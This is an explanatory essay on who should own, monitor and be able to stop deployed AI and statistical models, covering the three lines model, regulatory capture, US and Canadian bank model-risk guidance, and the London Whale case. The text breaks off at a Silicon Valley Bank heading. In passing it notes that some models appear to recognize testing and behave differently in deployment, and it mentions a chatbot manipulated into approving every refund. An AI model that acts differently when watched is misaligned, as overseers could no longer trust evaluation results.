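# Who inside an organization should own the behavior of a deployed AI model

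## What does it mean to own a deployed model's behavior?

A deployed model is an AI or statistical model in real use, together with the software and procedures around it. A bank may use one to score loan applicants, a hospital to identify patients whose condition is about to worsen, and a shop to answer customers' questions. The vendor is the company that supplies the model, and the deployer is the organization that puts it to use. One company can be both, as when an AI lab offers the public a chatbot built on its own model. The model owner is the person or unit accountable for the model's use and performance.

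Who should own a deployed model's behavior is less settled than one might expect. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports on three workshops that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology held in 2025 with more than 200 people from government, industry and universities. Participants asked several times who should do the monitoring and who has to put things right after an incident. One of their questions was, "If anything is found, who can act on it?"

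### Why approval at launch does not settle the matter

Before launch, developers test a model in a controlled setting, and someone approves it based on the results. Rao and colleagues list reasons why such tests fall short. The same input can produce different outputs on different runs. Real users do things that testers didn't anticipate. Some models have shown signs of recognizing when they are being tested, so they may behave differently in deployment. Even a good test measures the model only as it was at the time.

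Drift is a change in a model's performance caused by changes in its data, users or surroundings. A loan model trained on data from years of low interest rates may misjudge borrowers once rates rise, even if nobody has changed its code. Drift is hard to detect because monitoring requires comparing the model's output with correct answers. Rao and colleagues note that these answers are often late, expensive or unavailable. For example, a bank learns whether a borrower repays only after months or years.

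Vendor updates change the model itself, sometimes overnight. A clinic's note-taking tool may stop recording drug doses after the vendor swaps in a newer model. Workshop participants said it was hard to keep up with vendors' rapid releases and to check each new feature against their own policies before it went live.

People can start using a deployed model for new purposes without any change to the software. For example, an insurer might buy a tool to draft letters, and a few months later the claims staff are asking it which claims to refuse. Misuse can start with one inventive person, such as a shopper who finds wording that makes a refund chatbot approve any request and posts it online.

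Some faults appear only at scale. Suppose a hiring filter slightly marks down applicants with a career gap. No applicant could notice, and neither would a tester with two hundred sample CVs, but over half a million applications, thousands of people would lose an interview. As Rao and colleagues observe, incident reports are a poor tool for detecting such harm, since it can spread over thousands of people and be invisible in each case.

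### Five tasks, and who can hold them

Ownership of a model's behavior after launch comes down to five tasks:

- **Watching:** noticing that the behavior has changed or is doing harm.
- **Judging:** deciding whether the change matters, and how much.
- **Repairing:** correcting the model, or the software and procedures around it.
- **Stopping:** restricting the model, rolling it back or switching it off.
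- **Answering for the outcome:** explaining what happened to customers, regulators and the board, and bearing the consequences.

One person could in principle do all five tasks, but each requires something different. Watching requires access to data, judging requires knowledge of both the model and the business, repairing requires the technical means to make changes, and stopping requires power. The fullest form of that power is stop authority, which lets its holder restrict or switch off a model without the consent of those who profit from it.

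An invented case shows how the tasks can be separated. A bank's customer chatbot runs on a language model hosted by a vendor. One Tuesday night the vendor installs a new version, and from Wednesday the chatbot tells customers that cash withdrawals abroad are free. This is true only for holders of one premium account, and everyone else pays 2.5%. The answers are fluent and polite, and customers ask for a human less often, so the measure the product team tracks improves. Twelve days later, when card statements go out, the call center starts to get complaints.

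| Task | Who holds it in this bank | What it takes | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching | Product team and call center | Reading samples of fee answers; passing on complaints | The chart looks like success, and call-center staff file the complaints under "cards" |
| Judging | Model risk unit, which reports outside the product team | Comparing the answers with the bank's price list | The unit hears of the fault only when the product team mentions it |
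| Repairing | Vendor for the model; product team for the instructions and documents around it | Restoring the old version, or pointing fee questions to the price list | The vendor may have retired the old version |
| Stopping | Head of the product team; the model risk unit too, if the bank has given it stop authority | Blocking fee questions, or switching the chatbot off | The head's savings target depends on the chatbot |
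| Answering for the outcome | Head of retail banking, and above that person the board | Finding and telling the customers, refunding them, dealing with the regulator | Without the chat logs nobody knows whom to refund |

The call center sees the fault first but has no power over the chatbot. The vendor can undo the update but cannot tell the customers, because it does not know who they are. The bank knows its customers but may not know there was an update. It can still block fee questions within minutes, long before anyone has found the cause. If it waits for the vendor's diagnosis, it will keep giving customers wrong advice. This is a good reason to make stopping a fault and repairing it separate responsibilities.

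The same gaps appear outside the invented bank. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) argue that no single party can see every sign of harm, because those signs are scattered among vendors, cloud companies and the firms that build on their products. They cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. So a dashboard covers only part of the monitoring a bank needs to assign.

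Departments don't compete for the job either. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with fifteen professionals in Ireland and the UK whose companies use AI in their core business. Ten said that lines of responsibility needed to be clearer. Some described departments that wanted another department to handle AI compliance because the paperwork kept them from their real goals. Three saw the provider of the AI system as accountable for it. EU law does place primary responsibility on the provider, but the bank in the example would still have to deal with its angry customers. The sample is small and drawn from the researchers' own networks, so it can't show how common the confusion is, but it does show that the confusion persists in companies well past the pilot stage.

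### Four designs and the three lines

Organizations can give the work, or most of it, to four kinds of watcher.

An **embedded team** is made up of the organization's own staff, who monitor the model from inside the product, business or clinical unit that builds or uses it, like the product team in the example. An **independent internal unit** is also part of the organization but reports to someone outside the unit that builds or uses the model, as the bank's model risk staff do. The **vendor** can monitor its own product across all its customers. A **third-party monitor** is an outside body that checks the model or the organization running it, even if its staff work in the organization's building. Most real arrangements mix these, but the mix matters less than who holds each task and, above all, who can stop the model.

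Many companies already have terms for dividing such work, taken from the three lines model. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) publishes the best-known version. The first line delivers the product or service and manages the risks that come with it. The second line contributes expertise, monitors the first line and challenges it. (Banks have a demanding standard for challenging models, called effective challenge.) The third line is internal audit, which reports independently to the board on how well the other two are working. The IIA issued a new text in July 2026, according to its *Statements of Position*. Mims (2026) reports in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* that the new text keeps the core structure.

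An embedded team sits in the first line. An independent internal unit sits in the second line if it works as part of management, and in the third if it is internal audit. According to the IIA, auditors protect their independence by staying out of management's decisions and by not vouching for anything they have recently run themselves. An auditor who switched off the bank's chatbot would later have to audit that decision. The authority to switch off a model therefore belongs with the first or second line. But the IIA's 2020 text describes second-line roles as "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines. So in a company that follows the IIA's model, nobody below the board has both that authority and full independence.

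The vendor is outside the deployer's three lines. It may have three lines of its own, but they primarily manage the vendor's own risk, and somebody in the deployer's first line still has to manage the risk of relying on the vendor. A third-party monitor corresponds to what the IIA calls an external assurance provider, which is outside the three lines and supplements them. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes a 2015 proposal to count bank supervisors and external auditors as a fourth line, but that version never became nearly as popular as the original three-line model.

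Schuett cites a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, in which 75% of those who knew the three lines model said their organization followed it. But he found no good study of whether it lowers risk. It failed to prevent past scandals, which counts a little against it, though the companies involved may have applied it badly. Schuett still recommends it to AI companies, and he thinks the results depend mostly on how a company puts it into practice. The model is best used to describe who has which role, and it can't be used to predict whether the people in those roles will speak up.

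### Capture, and two things that look like it

Capture occurs when a watcher serves the interests of those it watches. The literature on it deals mostly with government agencies and the industries they regulate. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a strict test (quoted in full in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*) that regulation must consistently or repeatedly turn away from the public interest and toward the industry's, and that the industry must have caused this by its own "intent and action". That last condition is too narrow inside a company. Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, pointed out that the same outcomes can arise without corruption. A reviewer who has lunch with the product team every day may soften a report without anybody having planned it.

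Reviewers can come under pressure through their pay, careers and budgets. Pay is the most obvious. McCormack and colleagues heard that company bonuses often depended on getting a system certified, so people could earn money by doing the bare minimum or even lying. The companies also paid their outside auditors, some of whom talked through the findings before writing anything official. Career pressure works more slowly. A reviewer who hopes to move to the product side next year has a reason not to make enemies there, and an outside evaluator may hope for a job with the client. Budgets affect whole units. If the executive whose products a unit reviews also decides how many people it may hire, the unit can feel pressure without ever being threatened.

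*Dependence for information* can mislead even an honest reviewer. One criticism of the three lines, which Schuett reports, is that the second line may not realize it sees only what the first line chooses to show it. In the example, the model risk unit might carefully review fifty chatbot transcripts, all picked by the product team. *Familiarity* is the hardest to prevent because it grows out of ordinary working life. ProMarket summarizes three mechanisms that Kwak identified in financial regulation: regulators lean toward the views of people they consider part of their own group, people they think have higher status than they do, and people they know socially. All three are likely in a company where the reviewers used to be engineers and engineers have the highest status.

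Capture also comes in degrees. Moss and Carpenter distinguish strong capture, where regulation does more harm than good, from weak capture, where it does less good than it could but is still worth having. They suspect that most regulatory systems, perhaps all, are weakly captured. If this carries over to companies, some sympathy between a model's reviewers and its builders is a reason to ask how much it weakens the review, but not a reason to abolish the review.

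Outsiders are often too quick to diagnose capture. In 1892 the railroad lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal body that supervised railroads. Olney wrote that the older such a commission got, the more it would lean toward the railroads' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss object that it shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the outcome expected to happen.

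Suppose the bank's chatbot gives wrong fee advice for three weeks and the model risk unit doesn't stop it. The unit may have noticed the error and played it down to please the product team, which is capture. It may have read the transcripts and missed the error, which is incompetence. Or it may have written a clear warning on the second day to a manager who was free to ignore it, which means the unit lacked power. Customers can't tell these three cases apart. The reviewers may also sincerely believe that a 2.5% fee is too small to justify switching off a useful service, an innocent explanation close to one that gave Kwak trouble in his own work.

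The outcome alone doesn't show whether a review unit lacked power, was incompetent or came under somebody's influence, but records can help. A dated warning that nobody acted on points to lack of power. Mistakes on cheap and expensive problems alike suggest incompetence, while a unit that reliably catches small faults but misses those that would cost a lot of revenue to fix has probably come under somebody's influence. A written mandate also helps, because without one the company has no standard to measure the unit's conduct against. Carpenter, in a piece for ProMarket, proposes a comparable test for agencies, which measures their conduct against the purpose of the statutes they serve.

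An organization that misdiagnoses the problem will choose the wrong remedy. Training will not help reviewers if nobody reads their warnings, and the authority to stop a deployment achieves nothing if the unit that holds it does not want to use it.

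## How do banks divide responsibility for their models?

Banks used models to price loans and measure trading risk long before chatbots were common, and US regulators issued guidance on who should be responsible for those models. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued the main text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, in 2011. It is known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The OCC supervises national banks, and the Federal Reserve supervises bank holding companies and some state banks. On April 17, 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter and looser text, SR 26-2. SR 11-7 still explains in more detail how to divide the work, and the new text is hard to follow without it.

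The regulators described two ways a model can cause damage. The model can be wrong because of bad data, faulty code or a mistaken assumption. Or people can use a sound model for something it doesn't suit, as when a bank applies a mortgage model to a kind of customer it has never lent to before. Developers can do a lot about faulty code but little about how a branch manager uses the output two years later, so a bank that leaves everything to its developers remains exposed to misuse.

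### Owners, controllers and auditors

In SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve and OCC divided the work into three roles: ownership, controls and compliance. The business unit generally owns the model, since it profits from the model's decisions and also takes the risk. As owner, it is ultimately accountable, which includes making sure that the model has passed validation (checks before launch and during use that it does what it is meant to do). The unit must also tell the rest of the bank promptly about new or changed models and give validators all the information they need. SR 11-7 left banks to decide who fills the role, whereas UK rules make a named senior manager answerable.

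Control staff measure the risk, set and monitor limits, and manage the independent validation. They also "should have the authority to restrict the use of models," which is the closest the guidance comes to granting authority to stop a model. They may let a model run temporarily before its validation is complete, but only under further controls, such as a deadline and limits on use.

SR 11-7 doesn't settle what happens when the business appeals a restriction on a model. The regulators wanted the validators' boss to have enough rank to get problems fixed, and they counted support from higher management as part of that person's influence. The power to restrict a model therefore depends partly on executives who also want the business to make money. This arrangement came under strain at JPMorgan and Silicon Valley Bank.

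Model owners and control staff must both follow the bank's own policies, and internal audit checks that they do. Auditors verify that validations happen on time, that limits on models work, and that validators have incentives to report what they find, but they don't repeat the validations. They report to the board, which is ultimately responsible but usually delegates the daily work to senior management. Auditors who helped with a validation may not help assess the overall system, for the same reason that the IIA keeps auditors out of management decisions.

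A bank can assign these responsibilities only if it knows which models it has. SR 11-7 therefore asked for an inventory of every model in use, in development or recently retired, with one party in charge of it for the entire firm. Each entry gives the model's purpose, its actual use, any restrictions on it, the people responsible for development and validation, and the dates of past and planned checks. It should also list the model's inputs, including other models. If someone finds a fault in a house-price model that feeds a mortgage model, the inventory shows whom to warn.

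### Effective challenge

The guiding principle of SR 11-7 is effective challenge. The Federal Reserve and OCC defined it as critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. It depends on incentives, competence and influence. A review unit with the wrong incentives may defer to the model's developers, one without competence may miss the model's flaws, and one without influence may be unable to get them fixed.

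Reviewers have a stronger incentive to challenge a model when they work apart from its developers. The regulators also wanted banks to tie reviewers' pay and performance ratings to the quality of their validations and to how critical and unbiased they were. A validator whose bonus depends on how many models pass by year-end has an incentive to pass weak ones, even if she and the developers report to different executives.

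Competence means technical skill plus a good knowledge of the business that uses the model. People usually learn how a trading desk works by spending time with traders, but that familiarity can lead to capture, and the guidance doesn't resolve this tension. The regulators did say that a developer is an important source of information about a model but can't be the only one.

Influence comes from explicit authority, standing in the organization and backing from above. It is the easiest of the three to check. The regulators suggested looking for cases in which the bank changed a model, or its use of one, because of a validation. If a unit has completed two hundred validations and none has led to a change, the unit probably lacks influence. A unit can inflate the number of changes with trivial ones, so a high count doesn't prove that it has influence.

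Complaints from a model's users are not a sufficient check on it, even though users have a strong interest in a model that works and often know the business better than any reviewer. SR 11-7 welcomed their questions but warned that they would mostly challenge results that hurt them. Suppose a trading desk has a limit on how much risk it may take, and a model measures that risk. If the model overstates the risk, the desk has to sell positions, and its head will quickly complain. If the model understates it, the desk can take bigger positions and earn more, so it has little reason to complain. Users may even conclude that a model is safe because its results look good for the bank. Their complaints are therefore a biased sample of a model's errors, and the missing errors include those that can cause a bank to fail.

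Users also tend to ignore the parts of a model that don't affect their own numbers, and to hold back criticism when a correction looks expensive, so the regulators wanted people outside the business line to criticize models too.

### Monitoring after launch

Under SR 11-7, monitoring begins when a model goes into real use. For example, a bank might decide on car loans using a model that estimates each applicant's chance of defaulting within two years.

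The bank starts with *process verification*, checking that every part of the model works as designed. Someone confirms that the data still arrive complete and in the expected form, that only approved people can alter the code, and that a log records every change. If a data supplier switches its income figures from monthly to annual, every applicant's income will appear twelve times higher, even though nobody has changed the model. The Federal Reserve and OCC singled out spreadsheets that staff build for themselves as particularly prone to problems.

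*Benchmarking* compares the model's inputs and outputs with an alternative, such as credit bureau data. A gap between the two calls for an investigation, but it doesn't prove the bank's model wrong, because the benchmark is only another prediction. Close agreement is evidence in the model's favor, but it can mislead, because two models built on data from the same prosperous years may make the same errors.

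The bank also studies *overrides*, the cases in which staff set aside the model's answer. A loan officer who approves an applicant the model rejected may have information the model lacks, or may just like the applicant. To find out, the bank records the reasons and follows the loans. If officers approve 150 rejected applicants, and a year later these borrowers are paying as reliably as the ones the model accepted, the officers know something the model should include. SR 11-7 treats a high rate of overrides, or overrides that consistently improve results, as a sign that the model needs revision.

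*Outcomes analysis* compares the model's forecasts with what happened. Its best-known form is back-testing, which uses data from a period that the developers didn't use to build the model. The bank has to wait as long as the forecast covers, which is two years for the car loans. That is a long time to keep lending with a bad model, so the bank also tracks early warning signs, such as the share of new borrowers who miss one of their first three payments. These signs don't replace the back-test. When developers adjust the model, the bank tests the old and new versions against the same outcomes. If the new version does no better, it needs more work before it replaces the old one.

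Finally, the bank reviews each model at least once a year to check whether it works as intended and whether the existing checks are sufficient. This review can be brief and simply confirm earlier work. Banks should also repeat the more extensive full validation at a fixed interval of their choosing, and validate any material change to a model separately.

The regulators accepted that developers and users, rather than the independent unit, are sometimes best placed to do validation work, provided that an independent party reviews it critically and adds its own checks. They also wanted banks to set limits for acceptable error and to redevelop a model whose results keep falling outside them. Agreeing on the limits beforehand makes it harder for the model's owner to argue afterward that an error was small.

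### A back-test in numbers

SR 11-7 illustrates back-testing with value-at-risk, or VaR, a measure of how much a bank's trading could lose over a short period. If a trading desk has a one-day 99% VaR of $10 million, it should lose more than that on only one trading day in a hundred. Each such day is called an exception. A year has about 250 trading days, so a sound model should produce about 2.5 exceptions a year.

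The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, the international body that sets capital standards for banks, sorts the yearly count into three zones. Up to four exceptions is green, five to nine is yellow, and ten or more is red. To see how often a sound model lands in each zone, suppose that every day has a 1% chance of an exception and that the days are independent of each other. The chance of exactly *k* exceptions is then

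P(*k*) = C(250, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(250 − *k*)

where C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* days out of 250. For *k* = 0 this gives 0.99^250, or about 8%. Adding the chances for zero to four exceptions gives the green zone, and the other zones follow in the same way. The last column of the table repeats the sum for a bad model, one that produces exceptions on 2% of days, twice as often as it should.

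| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Chance for a sound model (1% of days) | Chance for a bad model (2% of days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 89.2% | 43.9% |
| 5 to 9 | Yellow | 10.8% | 53.1% |
| 10 or more | Red | 0.025% (about 1 in 4,000) | 3.0% |

A bank with twenty sound models should expect about two yellow results a year by chance. A red result is very unlikely to be due to chance. A green result is only weak evidence that a model is sound, since the bad model gets a green result 44% of the time. Within the yellow zone, more exceptions are stronger evidence of a problem. Five exceptions are 2.7 times as likely from the bad model as from the sound one, and seven are 11 times as likely.

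The timing of the exceptions can be as informative as their number. The Federal Reserve and OCC told banks to look for clusters of exceptions. Four in a single week would leave the desk in the green zone for the year, but a sound model would almost never produce four so close together if exceptions were independent from day to day.

The roles determine who has to act on each result. After a green result, routine monitoring continues. After a yellow one, validators have to find out whether the model leaves out something important, contains some other error, or is sound and the result was bad luck. The desk, as model owner, has to give them its data, and control staff decide whether to tighten the limits in the meantime. After a red result, control staff have good grounds to restrict the model at once, and the owner has to get it repaired or replaced while senior management makes sure this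 happens. The count also affects how much capital the bank must hold against trading losses, so the desk has a financial reason to care about the outcome.

Independence matters most in the yellow zone. One sound model in nine ends up there, so the head of the desk can claim that the desk's model is one of them. The bank needs someone with no money at stake to check that claim.

### What changed in April 2026

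SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is 12 pages long, compared with 21 for SR 11-7. The agencies attributed the changes to supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modeling. In its announcement, the OCC (2026) also described the revision as part of its efforts to reduce unnecessary burden on banks.

| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
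|---|---|---|
| Which banks | All banks, with lighter work for small ones | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Force | All banks should make sure their practices conform | No enforceable standards, and no supervisory criticism for non-compliance alone |
| Which models | Methods that turn data into quantitative estimates | Only complex ones; simple arithmetic, fixed rules, and generative and agentic AI are out of scope |
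| Effective challenge | Incentives, competence, influence | Expertise, sufficient independence, standing and influence |
| Quality of validation | Depends on critical review, generally by people with no stake in the result | Depends on the rigor of the review, whatever the organizational structure |
| Review | At least once a year | Timing varies with the model and with practical constraints |
| Owner | Business unit, with ultimate accountability for use and performance | No defined owner; banks identify who is responsible for key activities |
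| Power to restrict a model | Control staff should have it | No such clause |
| Internal audit | Assesses the whole system and reports to the board | Evaluates it where audit is part of the bank's practice |
| Inventory | Banks should keep one for the whole firm | Common industry practice |
| Vendors | Should provide test results and monitor their product; banks plan for losing them | May withhold code, data or methods; banks still validate and monitor |

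The $30 billion threshold is new, as the consultancy Management Solutions (2026) points out. A smaller bank may still find the guidance relevant if it relies on many complex models or does business outside ordinary community banking. The OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that its guidance didn't require them to validate models every year, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin issued with the new text.

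The clause on supervisory criticism still lets examiners act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices, but that generally means waiting until the trouble is serious. Under the old text, a validator arguing with the head of a trading desk could say that the examiners would object. This was probably a useful argument for someone with little power of their own, but it is now weaker. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has objected to the broader trend and called on regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder to criticize banks, because they could hinder oversight as AI risks grow.

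The new text's sentence about organizational structure probably changes less than critics might suggest. SR 11-7 already said that independence "should be judged by actions and outcomes", and that separate reporting lines were one way to support it. The Federal Reserve and its partners still ask for reviewers who are independent enough to stay objective. They also list the different reporting lines of developers and validators as a possible source of conflicting incentives. Their basic point is sound, because a separate unit is of little use if it approves everything.

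SR 11-7 set a default that validators should generally have no responsibility for building or using a model and no stake in whether it is judged valid, though it allowed exceptions. SR 26-2 has no such default. The difference matters in practice because an examiner or a board member can check reporting lines on an organization chart today, but may have to wait years for the outcomes that show whether a review was rigorous. A bank that judges reviews only by results may not learn that its reviewers were too lenient until it has lost money.

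Some of the omissions matter more than the sentence about structure. SR 26-2 no longer defines the role of model owner or includes the control staff's authority to restrict a model. Reviewers should still have the standing and influence to bring about changes, but standing is harder to invoke in an argument than a written power. The agencies also dropped the advice on reviewers' pay and the analysis of overrides. They kept the praise for user feedback but left out the warning that users rarely challenge results in their favor. Banks can keep all of these practices, and one that has had them for fifteen years may well do so, but a new bank working from SR 26-2 alone would have to develop them itself.

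SR 26-2 also makes it easier to use a model before validation is complete. SR 11-7 already allowed this for some models and gave lack of data as an example of a reason, whereas SR 26-2 gives "an urgent business need". The bank should then tell the people affected about the model's limitations and consider tighter limits or closer monitoring. Since the business unit is usually the one that knows how urgent its needs are, this exception depends heavily on someone outside the unit being able to refuse.

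Both texts leave the bank responsible for checking what it buys from vendors. SR 11-7 went further and told banks to require evidence from the vendor about how the product works, keep as much knowledge in-house as possible and plan for losing the vendor. New guidance on vendors and other third parties may follow. The agencies proposed it in September 2026, and the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) shows that they were still collecting comments in November.

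### The gap for generative AI

The three agencies left generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy) out of SR 26-2 because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other machine learning, so it applies to the car-loan model but not to a customer chatbot that misstates a fee. The chatbot also fitted SR 11-7 badly, because SR 11-7 defined a model by its quantitative output. It did, however, call for rigorous controls on more qualitative tools. Under SR 26-2, a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for anything the guidance doesn't cover.

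Bankers disagree about what the exclusion means. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion piece in American Banker, argues that the technology is moving too fast for a fixed framework and that existing expectations on risk still apply. Examiners' behavior supports that reading. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported in June that regulators had begun to ask about AI in routine examinations. State regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, followed in September. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) describes the questions, document requests and risk tiers that their umbrella group published for examiners. The state regulators' move matters especially for small banks, since most of them fall below the $30 billion mark.

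In April the agencies also promised to publish a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". Such a request invites banks and the public to comment before regulators decide what to do. On July 9, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consultancy CRA, still described the request as planned. The agencies don't appear to have published it by early December.

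On November 4 the OCC (2026), acting alone, gave its examiners a framework for "super intelligence", a term that a recent executive order applies to what the law had called artificial intelligence. The framework is meant mainly for generative and agentic systems, and one of its six "pillars" concerns who monitors a system and who is accountable for its use. The OCC bases the level of control on the harm a system could do, whatever its technical sophistication. For example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may need more control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents, and SR 26-2 covers neither.

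The law firm Morrison Foerster summarizes the framework in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). A bank may name accountable executives and an owner for each use of AI, keep a complete inventory, and document and test how it would suspend riskier systems. People who oversee a system without approving each action should be able to intervene in practice. The framework includes much of what SR 26-2 dropped, such as owners and a way to stop the system, but it creates no new requirements, and nearly every item is something a bank "may" do.

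### Canada's version

Canada's federal regulator of banks and insurers, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), published *Guideline E-23* in 2025, and it takes effect on May 1, 2027. The guideline applies to all federally regulated financial institutions, in proportion to their size and risk, and its definition of a model includes AI. Some firms had asked whether generative AI would be treated differently from traditional models. OSFI replied in the accompanying letter that its principles don't vary with the type of algorithm, although the guideline has some special considerations for AI.

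OSFI splits the work among more roles than the American texts do. An owner coordinates a model's development, deployment and monitoring, and may also be its developer or user. A reviewer assesses the model and recommends whether to approve it. An approver, often a committee, decides whether the bank can start or keep using the model. This gives the approver close to stop authority, at least when a model comes up for approval. Between approval decisions, the bank needs contingency plans and a procedure for escalating problems, but the guideline doesn't specify who can switch the model off.

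OSFI also gives the model owner a weaker role than SR 11-7 does, making the owner a coordinator rather than someone with ultimate accountability. SR 11-7 generally called for validators who neither built nor used the model, while OSFI specifically requires reviews to be independent only of development. A reviewer from the department that uses the model might therefore qualify, unless the bank's policies or OSFI's general call for objectivity rule that out.

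The guideline ties the frequency of reviews to a model's risk rating instead of setting a fixed interval. It also lists events that should prompt a review, such as a modification, a significant change in the data or a breach of performance limits. These events can lead to a review months before a yearly one would be due, but only if someone notices them. The inventory helps because it must record the owner, reviewer and approver of every model with more than negligible risk, along with the version in use, the approved uses and the date of the next review.

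Vendor updates are the hardest case. Firms often can't control when a vendor changes its model, so they asked OSFI for a grace period to validate changes after the new version had gone live. OSFI refused, though it lets firms set an exceptions policy for limited and specific uses. It also declined to make allowances for vendors that won't share documentation. A bank whose chatbot vendor installs new versions overnight will probably have to negotiate advance notice or the right to stay on the old version until reviewers have validated the new one.

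Canadian banks may face rules beyond E-23. In October 2026, seven months before the guideline takes effect, *Canada's banking regulator weighs new rules for AI risks* (Chouiekh, 2026) reported that OSFI was already considering new minimum standards for banks because of risks from frontier models and autonomous agents.

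## Did independent model review in banks hold up under pressure?

In January 2012 JPMorgan Chase had risk limits, a chief risk officer and a central group that reviewed other units' models. SR 11-7 had been issued nine months earlier. One trading unit still replaced its risk model with one that roughly halved its measured risk, and the unit lost at least $6.2 billion that year.

### The London Whale

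The unit was the Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. It held a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies pay their debts. One trader in London took positions so large that other traders nicknamed him the London Whale.

The fullest account is the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), by staff of both parties. The bank's own Management Task Force had reported two months earlier. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, noted that the Task Force's view of the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, matched the conclusions Dimon had already reached about himself. The Task Force's report is therefore weak evidence about the bank's leadership, but it is better evidence about the model, where the Task Force admitted a string of embarrassing mistakes.

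In mid-January the portfolio put both the office and the whole bank over their limits for value-at-risk (VaR). Selling some positions would have fixed both breaches. Instead, Dimon and the bank's chief risk officer approved a higher bank-wide limit until the end of the month. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, a notice about the breach had already included a forecast that a new model would cut the office's VaR by 44%. *Influence* failed first, because the limit was supposed to let risk staff restrain the traders, and senior management loosened it when it began to do so.

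The office's own staff had built the new model. Its creator had never built a VaR model before and worked for the head of the trading team whose risk it would measure. Some of the traders thought the old model overstated their risk. They may have been right, but SR 11-7 had warned banks about this kind of one-sided challenge from a model's users, so this was a failure of *incentives*.

The bank's Model Review Group was separate from the trading office. Its reviewers saw that the calculation ran through a chain of spreadsheets, with staff copying and pasting data by hand, and recognized that this could cause errors. They accepted limited back-testing, and when one error turned up, people treated it as a one-off. Meanwhile, the trading office was pressing for approval before the temporary limit expired. The group approved the model on January 30, with a plan for the office to automate the calculation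 later, but the office never did. The office's reported VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, which ended the breach.

The main failure at this step again seems to have been the reviewers' lack of influence, though the thin back-testing also suggests a lack of competence. The reviewers had identified the most dangerous weakness, the manual spreadsheets, and approved the model anyway. The Task Force found some evidence that they had hurried because of the pressure and may have become readier to overlook operational flaws. If they could safely have refused to approve the model before March, they would have had time to do the back-tests.

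The daily running of the model also lacked independence. The employee who ran it reported to the person who had created it, so reporting a mistake in the model would have meant telling the boss about their own error.

### Dividing by the sum

The model contained a serious mistake. Its estimate of how much the portfolio might lose depended on how much certain market rates tended to move. One of these was the hazard rate, an estimate of how likely a company is to default within a given time. The modeler meant to divide each change in this rate by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum.

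If a hazard rate rises from 2.0% to 2.2%, the relative change should be the difference divided by the average of the two rates, 0.2 / 2.1, or 9.5%. The spreadsheet divided by their sum instead, and 0.2 / 4.2 is 4.8%. Since the sum of two numbers is twice their average, the spreadsheet halved every movement it measured this way. Campbell (2016), in *How to Keep Your Spreadsheets Out of the Headlines*, describes the result as a volatility measure that was wrong by a factor of two.

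The mistake probably does not explain the whole fall in VaR. The new model also differed from the old one by design, and the Task Force could not establish how many instruments the mistake affected or when it entered the spreadsheet.

Even so, a proper back-test should have exposed an error of this size. If daily gains and losses follow a normal distribution, a 99% VaR lies 2.33 standard deviations below the average. A VaR half that size lies 1.16 standard deviations below it, and losses exceed it on about 12% of days instead of 1%. That comes to about 30 exceptions over 250 trading days, three times the number that puts a model in the Basel Committee's red zone, and seven or eight in a single quarter. Real portfolios have more extreme days than a normal distribution predicts, so the exact count would differ, but hardly by enough for the model to pass.

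With its VaR back under the limit, the office kept buying. The portfolio's net size grew from $51 billion at the start of the year to $157 billion by the end of March. In February, another of the bank's models estimated losses over a full year at $6.3 billion. The office's senior risk manager called the figure "garbage". Its near match with the final loss is partly luck, but the gap between the two models was large enough to need an investigation.

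In May the bank went back to the old model and revised the office's reported average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

A correct spreadsheet might not have prevented the losses. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and warning thresholds between January and April, across several measures. The traders carried on despite most of them. A more accurate model would have reported more breaches, but the people in charge were already ignoring them, so the lack of influence looks more important than the flaws in the model.

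According to JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), a committee of directors recommended that the board specify the capability, stature and independence it expected of risk staff. The committee also recommended fuller reports to the board's risk committee on how the bank approved models and responded when a unit exceeded its limits. It wanted internal audit to hire people who understood risk and to examine the risk function more systematically.

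### Silicon Valley Bank

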